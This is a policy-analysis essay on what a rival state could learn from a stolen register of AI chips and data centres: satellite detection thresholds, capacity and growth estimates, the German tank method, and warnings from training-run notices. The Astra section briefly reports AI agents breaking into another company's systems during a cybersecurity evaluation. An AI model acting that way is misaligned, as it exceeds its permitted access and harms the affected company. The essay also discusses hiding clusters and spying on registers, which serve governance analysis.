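On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported about 27% in July, when the database had just over 60 sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in mid-September. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024, so some of the missing computing power is in buildings whose addresses are well known. The 46% is therefore better read as a minimum for what a determined analyst could find from open sources. A rival with money need not rely on free data, since the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model based partly on satellite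 images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The five largest sites in the database are all American:

| Site | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 |
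| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 |

A rival choosing which sites to watch, as in the 20-site example, could start from this free list. It would have to keep checking for changes, though. In the previous edition, which covered 96 sites, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000, and Prometheus was not in the top five. The order of the last two sites is also unreliable because the 1,000-chip gap between them is far smaller than the likely error. A register could rank them correctly, but that would not help a rival already watching both.

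### How small a cluster can be before it disappears

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has tried to estimate how large a cluster must be for intelligence services to find it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States, China and others would bring nearly all AI chips under monitoring. Each country would need confidence that the others had no secret clusters. In notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000. They consider it unclear whether the services could locate those with 1,000,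 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically covers a large area, has a substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The largest also need big transmission lines. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from above. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. Many of the biggest sites have also appeared in the press.

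This is an informed judgement that has not been tested on clusters of known size. Companies announced many of the famous sites themselves, but the builder of a secret cluster will not announce it.

The thresholds are easier to judge when converted into electrical power. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power for its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger, which has less efficient Chinese chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 with its server takes about 1.3 kilowatts.

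| H100-equivalents | MIRI's judgement | Power at Colossus 2's efficiency | Power with H100s | Power at Horinger's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 84 MW | 130 MW | 210 MW |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably locate it | 8.4 MW | 13 MW | 21 MW |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.84 MW | 1.3 MW | 2.1 MW |

Epoch warns that it may have missed many AI data centres below 100 megawatts. MIRI's lower threshold is between 8 and 21 megawatts, so an intelligence service would have to find sites roughly a twelfth to a fifth of that size. It might well do so with better satellites, intercepted messages and informants, but Scher and colleagues do not show that it could.

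The table also suggests that thresholds in H100-equivalents will go out of date. Satellites detect buildings, heat and power lines, and each generation of chips does more computing with the same power. At Colossus 2's efficiency, even a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 100 megawatts. A Chinese cluster with the same computing power is easier to see for now because it needs about two and a half times as much electricity.

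### Where a register would add most

A stolen register would most clearly help a rival find mid-sized sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is small by current standards, but running at 40% of its theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A rival that cares about such runs cannot ignore clusters of this size, but there may be too many ordinary-looking buildings to check them all.

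The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have helped a thief least in finding the largest clusters, although it sounds the most sensitive of the registers. Its threshold was 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, so it would have collected the addresses of sites that were already hard to hide. Finland's energy register would start at 0.5 megawatts and the American energy survey at 1 megawatt, low enough to include clusters of about 1,000 H100s. A thief could search these lists for data centres that satellites had missed, but would still have to work out which ones held AI chips.

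Another difficulty is that many data centres are "colocation" facilities, where several customers rent space in one building. An image of the cooling equipment gives at best a total for the building, so it cannot show that one tenant has 8,000 AI chips while the others run payroll systems. According to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch found that Meta's well-known Prometheus site was a mixture of weatherproof tents, colocation facilities and Meta's own buildings, and had to combine land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial images to estimate its capacity. A rival with a chip register that listed end users could tell the tenants apart, at least where the landlord knew who was using the machines.

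Entries for government clusters could be the most valuable part of a stolen register, but the register might exempt military sites. Scher and colleagues accept that foreign states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, so any entry for such a site would be very useful. A thief might learn more about government customers of commercial data centres. If a chip register named a defence ministry as the end user of chips in an ordinary building, a rival could learn of the ministry's presence there, which photographs of the building would not show.

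It is hard to tell from either satellite images or a register that separate sites are working together on one training run. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results over connections that carry 400 gigabits a second or more. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a newer family of methods, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could in theory reduce the connection speed needed to less than 100 megabits a second, about the speed of home broadband.

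Large companies could openly use methods like this to get around the limits of the local power grid. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable into a system drawing 10 gigawatts. Satellite images could reveal all 23 data centres without showing that they were working on the same job. Epoch's database wouldn't show this either, because it generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. If a register recorded connections between sites, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, a rival could see which buildings to count as one cluster.

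Rahman is more concerned with a developer that splits its chips among many tiny sites to avoid its own government's rules. He simulated sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, ordinary internet connections and up to two years for the run. A run of 10^25 operations would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, while a run of 10^26 would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Because each site has too little memory for a big model, the larger run would produce a model about as good as one that a single cluster had trained with a fifth of the computation. These figures extrapolate from published experiments to a much larger scale than anyone has tried. Rahman checked the simulator against a real distributed run that produced a model with 72 billion weights, but the simulated run at 10^26 used a model with 180 billion.

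If he is right, satellites could not find the sites, and an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of a run. A stolen register would not help, because the developer would have scattered the chips to stay off it. But if the government itself had scattered them to hide them from a rival, someone would have to keep a list of the sites to operate and repair them, and that list would be worth far more to the rival than a civilian register. Scattering is less attractive for the largest runs because of its cost, and Rahman himself writes that frontier-scale data centres are too big to hide.

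### Open and closed states

Much of Epoch's method depends on local governments putting permits online. Whether and how they do so varies within the United States and even more between countries. Without permits, analysts can still measure a finished building, but they know much less about what the owner will build next.

China publishes more about its data centres than its reputation suggests. For one building at Horinger, Epoch used a local government notice saying that the owner had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. VNET, which operates the Ulanqab site, announced its agreement with the city government in March 2024, as land clearing began. Plans also leak to the press. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner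 Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. An American agency with a copy of a Chinese register could check whether the chips had arrived, but couldn't tell from a list of addresses and chip counts whether DeepSeek had since decided to use them for training.

Public maps still show few of China's AI data centres. In July, Epoch's list of over 60 sites had only three in China. By November, Cottier and Bye had searched the country's main data-centre hubs broadly and examined several of the largest candidates, but found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's at Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. Yet Epoch's own estimate for Ulanqab is 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger's 81,000. Both assessments can be right, because Horinger's true figure could be as high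 as 141,000. Nobody working from open sources can therefore say with much confidence which of China's known AI data centres is the largest.

Outsiders could check some of this work. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch compared its figure of 286 megawatts for Horinger with figures of 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the backup generators. Agreement within 20% is good evidence about the power supply but doesn't confirm the number of chips. Cottier and Bye also found that Horinger would account for a plausible 11% of all 910C chips sold, but the sales figures were Epoch's own estimates, which they had already used to guess what was in the building.

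Assuming the wrong type of chip could make an estimate of a cluster's computing power far too high or too low. Xataka cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's latest chips are about two and a half times as efficient as Huawei's. That mistake is unlikely at Huawei's flagship campus, since Huawei probably wouldn't fill it with a competitor's products. The risk is greater at Ulanqab, where even the owner is a guess. If the chips there are recent Nvidia models, the same power supply could support around 300,000 H100-equivalents instead of 123,000.

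Most of China's computing power is outside Horinger and Ulanqab. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chinese companies rent about 1 million of these through foreign cloud services. Horinger and Ulanqab together account for less than 6% of the remaining 3.6 million. Epoch's top five sites, all American, total about 4.85 million, more than the estimate for everything China can use.

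The United States would therefore learn more about locations from a Chinese register than China would from an American one, if both registers were equally complete. Chinese analysts can already download a list of America's largest clusters, so a stolen register would mainly tell them about tenants, links between sites and smaller buildings. American analysts could still be missing some of China's main clusters. How many depends on what US intelligence has found, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* only expresses the hope that Washington secretly maintains a credible estimate.

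Even a complete Chinese register of domestic sites would leave out the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad. American officials would learn more about those from records they can legally demand, such as the monthly reports on chips shipped to Malaysia and its neighbours.

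## Counting a rival's capacity and its growth

A thief who adds up every entry in a register gets a national total of whatever officials chose to count, including sites too small or too new for outsiders to have noticed. Comparing two copies taken some months apart also shows how fast that total is growing.

### Installed, arriving and usable chips

The stock is the number of chips installed on a given day, and the flow is the number that arrive over a period such as a quarter. Usable capacity is the part of the stock that has electricity, shares a fast network and is free for one job. American exporters now file monthly reports that measure flow. The record in the Chip Security Act would measure only the stock abroad, and neither source would measure usable capacity.

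Analysts without a register mostly have to estimate the stock of chips from the flow of new ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who holds the world's AI chips mainly from the revenue that chipmakers report. A chipmaker records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and installation can take further weeks or months. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the average chip took three months to start work, the total delivered would be about 26% higher than the total in operation. A register of installed chips would remove that error.

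Usable capacity is harder to establish, even with a register. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and outsiders don't know the proportions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that organizations other than the leading developers use much of the world's AI computing power. A government could order companies to hand over their machines in an emergency, but it could not quickly connect machines in different cities.

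National totals of computing power can be a poor guide to which country could do the largest single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. But the largest US site in Epoch's database, Colossus 2, has 12 times the computing power of the largest Chinese site, VNET's at Ulanqab.

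### Growth from two copies

Suppose a rival steals a register that adds up to 1.0 million H100-equivalents and obtains a new copy three months later that adds up to 1.25 million. The flow, after subtracting any chips that operators retired, was 250,000. If the stock keeps growing by the same percentage:

annual growth = (1.25 ÷ 1.0)^4 ≈ 2.44 times

The stock might not keep growing by the same percentage. The country might instead keep adding 250,000 every quarter, in which case the stock would only double in a year. A third copy of the register would help distinguish the two, since the total would be 1.5 million with constant additions and about 1.56 million with constant percentage growth. But reporting errors could easily hide that 4% difference. One large site can also distort a quarter's growth figure. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 alone rose by 363,000 H100-equivalents between two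 editions of its database.

The same percentage error in both copies does not affect the calculated growth rate. If operators always report 20% too little, the totals become 0.8 million and 1.0 million, and the ratio is still 1.25. A change in coverage does distort the growth rate. If the first copy included 90% of the country's chips and the second 95%, because more companies had begun to comply, real growth was only about 18% in the quarter, or 1.97 times a year.

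The rival also needs to know the types of chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones were faster. A register that counted chips without naming the product would have shown only part of that growth.

To judge whether 2.44 times a year is fast, the rival can compare it with public figures for the world. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the world's total at 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The figures are compatible because Epoch measures additions since 2024, while the *AI Index* measures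 the total over a period that includes the faster growth of 2023. By either measure, the invented country is keeping up with the industry or falling slightly behind. The rival would learn much more from the theft if the country's capacity were growing at twice that rate.

### From chips to a training run

A rival can convert usable chips into the size of the training run they could complete:

training computation = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

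Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve in practice. For 200,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest training run known at the time.

At 100% utilisation, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for this cluster over 90 days at that number format. Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly double the limit. A realistic estimate for a well-run job is 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a badly run one would do less. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. If such problems cut utilisation to a hypothetical 25%, the same rated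 computing power would yield 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. This matters for any Chinese total because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power in rated speed, and warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance.

The rival cannot tell from the limit on the run's size how good the model will be, because that also depends on the training data, the model's design and later fine-tuning. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. The developer may also use the chips for something else, such as hundreds of smaller experiments or answering customers' questions.

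Operations per second are a particularly poor measure of how many users a cluster can serve, because serving them depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal totals in H100-equivalents could therefore differ greatly in how many agents they can run at once.

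### What a few serial numbers reveal

A thief may get only a fragment of a register, such as a repair log that mentions a few dozen entries. If officials numbered the entries in order, that can be enough to estimate the total. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after Allied efforts to count German tanks in the Second World War. With m as the highest number seen and k as how many were seen, the standard estimate is:

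estimated total = m + m/k − 1

The reasoning is simple. Below the highest number there are m − k numbers that the thief has not seen, which is m/k − 1 for each number in the sample. This is the average gap, and the list probably continues about one gap beyond the highest number seen. If a thief sees 50 entries and the highest is 980,000:

980,000 + 980,000 ÷ 50 − 1 = 999,599

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 980,000 to about 1.04 million, so a thief with fifty lines out of a million would know the total to within a few percent.

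Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how analysts at the American embassy in London used such markings from early 1943. Their first study of tanks drew on about 1,200 chassis numbers. Most came from captured paperwork, including tank log books, unit lists and the records of repair depots. After the war, the analysts could compare their monthly estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry:

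| Month | Tanks actually built | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier Allied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Conventional intelligence was wrong by a factor of four to eight. Ruggles and Brodie blame contradictory reports from agents and prisoners, which could support almost any figure, so analysts relied on what seemed reasonable.

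The analysts could sometimes make an estimate from very few tanks. Shortly before the Normandy landings in 1944, they had only two Panthers. Each rubber tyre on the wheels carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. For one manufacturer, the highest of about 20 mould numbers was 77, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British tyre makers knew how many tyres a mould could produce, which let the analysts work out the number of wheels and then the number of tanks. They estimated 270 Panthers for February 1944, and the true figure was 276.

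The formula assumes that the numbers start at 1, run without gaps and are all equally likely to turn up in the sample. German tank chassis numbers had gaps because each new model started at a fresh block of 100, and the factories often left the end of the previous block unused. The analysts noticed that numbers from early in a block were more common than numbers from late in one, and reduced their estimates accordingly. Gearbox numbers ran without gaps, so a few of them could be as useful as a large sample of chassis numbers.

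Some of the failures would have close parallels in a chip register. The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, when the true figure was 1,900, because Germany numbered experimental rockets in a separate series. A country that numbered its military clusters separately would mislead a thief in the same way. For the V-1 flying bomb, the analysts counted components and estimated that Germany built 18,000 in June and July 1944. It probably finished no more than 6,000, because it ran short of sheet metal for the final assembly. An analyst would make the same mistake by counting delivered AI chips that can't run yet because their data centres lack electrical transformers.

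A manufacturer's serial number is also less useful than the register's own entry number. Nvidia's customers are all over the world, so even a perfect count of its chips would not show how many are in one country.

Random identifiers defeat the method. If officials give each chip a number drawn at random from a range of a trillion, 50 entries will always produce an estimate of roughly a trillion, whether the country has 10,000 chips or 10 million. This protection is easy to add, but it does not hide each company's share of the register. A random sample of 50 entries in which 20 belong to one company suggests that the company holds about 40% of all entries, give or take 14 percentage points.

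A thief with two large random samples could also estimate the total from their overlap, as ecologists do when they mark and recapture fish. If two 10,000-entry samples have 100 entries in common, the register has about 10,000 × 10,000 ÷ 100 = 1 million entries. Officials can prevent this by using different random identifiers in each extract they share with another agency.

### What outsiders already estimate

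Published figures agree that the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) | Performance of the clusters in its dataset | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power since 2022, by the country where it ended up | 72% | About 10% |
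| Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's ownership data | Electrical power | Not given | About 11% |

The last figure makes China look stronger than a share measured in operations would, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Official Chinese figures can also be misread. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the government aimed for a national total of 300 × 10^18 operations per second in 2025, measured on 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion of these operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Someone who mistook it for a 16-bit figure would get about 300,000.

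Careless counting can produce much larger errors than that table suggests. TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, puts the United States alone at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the world. The ranking uses an Epoch dataset that lists both existing and planned clusters, and the US figure probably includes both.

For China, the greatest uncertainty is smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. Even if the other two thirds were known exactly, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia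 reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The Institute for Progress's figure of 3.6 million H100-equivalents inside China is higher still, but Epoch's smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, and a year's growth could explain much of the difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as minimums because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The Federal Reserve also leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

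An accurate Chinese register would narrow these ranges greatly, if owners had declared their smuggled chips. China would gain less from the total in an American register, because its analysts can already read Nvidia's quarterly results and because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. The American register would mainly show China how many of those companies' chips are in the United States and already running.

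### What a rival would do with the total

American officials could use the chip total in a stolen Chinese register to judge whether export controls work, especially if the register listed each chip's make. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the register showed far more Huawei chips than that forecast implies, the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory would be failing. If it showed large numbers of recent Nvidia chips, smuggling would be the problem.

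Officials also have to decide which chip exports to allow. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. That argument depends on an estimate of Chinese production, which officials could check against a register.

A domestic register would miss chips rented abroad. These could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress forecast reported by Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia. Tighter chip controls could reduce the domestic total while the total available to Chinese developers kept rising.

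A total could also help in negotiations. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose security processors on AI chips that would let countries prove to each other how they use the chips. Their plan includes an international register of chip factories, chips and data centres. They also consider agreements to preserve a balance of power. Any such agreement would need starting totals, and each government would have reasons to misstate its own. A state that had stolen the other's register could check the declared total, though it could not easily complain about a false one without revealing the theft.

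A state has the most money at stake when it uses the total to set its own spending. Military planners who face a range of estimates often prepare for the high end. If American planners think China has between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, they may plan for 2.9 million. A register total of 2 million would then reassure them, and a total of 4 million would alarm them.

The "missile gap" is a famous case in which counting a rival's weapons was reassuring. In the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many American officials believed the Soviets were taking the lead. The Gaither Committee, a presidential advisory panel, gave exaggerated estimates in 1957, as did the Air Force, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. From August 1960, American Corona satellites photographed Soviet territory, and in September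 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers that could hit the United States, which was probably still too high.

The better count eased fears in Washington that the Soviet Union could soon win a war with a surprise attack, but the United States continued its build-up, deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces were stronger than Soviet ones. Soviet leaders, who had encouraged the exaggerated estimates, now knew that Washington no longer believed them, and some historians count this among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. A state that had exaggerated its AI capacity might react just as badly to learning that a rival had the real figures.

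## Learning when large training runs begin

A chip's entry in the register, which lists its owner, address and computing power, does not change when the chip joins a training run. New chips arriving at a site can suggest that a developer is preparing a big run, but the developer may want them only to answer customers' questions. To learn when a run starts, a thief needs a record of plans or activity.

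### Records that show timing

Training-run notices, cluster reservations and workload logs all contain information about when large training runs begin. Notices go to a government, while reservations and logs normally stay with the operator. A reservation books a certain number of chips for a certain period. A workload log lists the jobs a cluster has run, with their times and the chips they used.

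A reservation can reveal a training run's likely start date and approximate maximum size before it begins. Suppose a developer books 100,000 chips for 90 days from 1 September. That is half as many chips as in the earlier 90-day example, so at the same speed and utilisation they are enough for a run of about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The thief would still not know whether the developer will use the chips for one large run or many small experiments.

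A cluster's job log can show when a large training run began, but only afterwards. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) mentions a log from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China that covers 880,000 jobs between March and August 2023, about 4,800 a day. A large training run would stand out there because it occupies so many chips for so long, although a run that crashes and resumes may appear as several jobs.

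No published scheme requires operators to give officials their reservations or logs. That could change if governments agreed to limit training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting meters on the chips to count clock cycles or something similar. A rival that stole these records would learn in detail what training a country had already done, but not when the next run would begin.

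### A calendar under the American draft

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft, which never took effect, would have given officials much earlier warning. In the Federal Register's example, a company's notice due on 15 April includes everything it plans until 15 October. A thief who copied the notice the day it arrived could learn of a run up to 183 days ahead.

The actual warning would depend on where the start date fell between notices and on how early the company made its plans. In these invented cases, the company files each notice on the day it is due:

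| Planned start | When the company decides | First notice to include the run | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Before 15 April | 15 April | 178 days |
| 20 October | Before 15 April | 15 July | 97 days |
| 10 July | 20 April | 15 July | None, since the run began five days earlier |

A company that always planned more than six months ahead would give between three and six months' warning, but one that decided quickly could start a run before telling the government anything.

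The draft did not list a start date among the required items, so the thief might learn only that a run would begin sometime in the next six months. Comparing two notices could narrow this down. The January notice covers plans until 15 July, so a run that first appears in the April notice probably starts between 15 July and 15 October. That inference fails if the company made or changed its plan after January.

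The company's answers to the follow-up questions, due within 30 days, would add more detail. If officials sent the questions on 15 April, the answers would be on file by 15 May, still five months before the end of the period. They could arrive later, because the draft set no deadline for sending the questions and an incomplete answer could add 14 days. A thief might therefore gain more by copying the file in late May than in April, despite losing a few weeks' warning.

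### The European Union's two-week rule

EU law already requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Under the July 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must give notice within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

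The last words matter most for timing. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise developers to estimate the total computation before they start the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. A developer that makes its estimate eight weeks before the run starts would have to notify at least six weeks before the start, while one that makes its estimate the day before could notify as late as 13 days after the run begins.

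A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking, because later training counts towards the total. Frontier training runs are far above the threshold. The 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours.

The Commission's guidelines call for less information than the American draft. In the notice, the developer should estimate the computation to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. The Commission does not ask for a start date, an address or a list of chips. However, one method in the guidelines is to estimate computation from the hardware, so some explanations may reveal how many chips the developer will use and for how long.

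According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers send these notices through a secure platform called EU SEND to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for ignoring it since 2 August 2026. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese or American spy who got into the AI Office's files might therefore find notices from the other country's companies, but could not count on finding models built only for a developer's own government.

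The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this category, though it may withhold trade secrets. Once a model is listed, anyone can learn that it exists, and the thief's only remaining advantage is the computation estimate.

### What a rival could do with the warning

Suppose a rival steals the April notice and learns of the run planned for 10 October, 178 days ahead. The run will take 90 days, so the rival has 268 days until it ends. Suppose also that, without the notice, the rival would have heard of the run from a leak 30 days after it began, with 60 days left. The theft then helps with any response that takes between 60 and 268 days to prepare. The rival could have prepared a faster response after the leak, and a slower one would not be ready in time even with the notice.

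Recruiting an informant among a developer's staff can take many months. A spy service that learned in April of a training run planned for October could concentrate on the people who would work on it. Timing also matters for stealing the model, because the finished weights do not exist until training ends. A service that expects only one good chance to copy them would not want to use it on the previous model.

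A foreign ministry could use the same months to consult allies, draft a proposal for limits or raise the matter while the developer can still change its plans, but it would have to avoid revealing how it knew. A government that wanted to stop the run by force or sabotage would also have to act before the run ended. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which the threat of such sabotage is meant to discourage states from bidding for AI dominance.

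Advance notice of a training run loses value in steps. Once the run starts, the rival can no longer prepare for the start, but it can still act before the run ends. After that, it has only the time before release. A public announcement removes most of the remaining value. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the company's statement that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at Stargate. A stolen notice of that run would have revealed something important months earlier, but very little by that evening.

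Old notices can still help a rival forecast model releases. If several notices show that a developer usually releases a model about eight months after the main training run begins, the rival can estimate when the developer will release its next model.

### One model, several starts

All of this assumes that a run has one clear start, but a developer could truthfully give several start dates for the same model. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first long pass over the data. Small experiments may come before it, and further training usually follows. The Commerce draft also covered later stages such as reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A developer may run RL on one model while pre-training the next, and may keep updating a model after release.

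The two governments' records would therefore differ on large RL runs. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that has already notified it about a model would probably not send another notice when a large RL run begins. The American draft would have required the developer to mention that run separately if it exceeded 10^26 operations.

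OpenAI gave an unusually detailed public account of such a run in August 2026. Its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, while smaller training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

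Even this account leaves the start date uncertain. OpenAI described the run as "planned" in the first post and as "restarted" in the second, so some of the training may have happened before the pause. A rival would need to know whether it did in order to predict when the run would end.

If the Commerce draft had been in force and the run had been large enough, OpenAI would have sent notices on 15 July and 15 October. A thief who had both notices could have missed the August pause, unless officials had asked about it in between. OpenAI reported the restart on its website four days after it happened.

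A rival could not rely on such announcements, though. Axios wrote that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other pauses went unannounced. OpenAI also chose what to reveal, and its two posts do not give the run's size, location or expected end. In 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*, the company disclosed only that it had recently started training its next model. In both cases the public heard after training had begun or resumed, whereas a notice could have revealed the plan months earlier.

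A rival that knew the exact date would still know little about what the model will be able to do. The European Commission calls even the amount of computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. The rival would learn more from the file of a developer that disputes its model's classification. The guidelines tell such a developer to include the benchmark results it has achieved or expects, and strongly advise it to describe the model's design, number of weights and training methods. That could give the rival a forecast of the model's abilities before training finished.

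### Signs of training from outside

A rival without notice of a training run might try to recognize one from a site's electricity use. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

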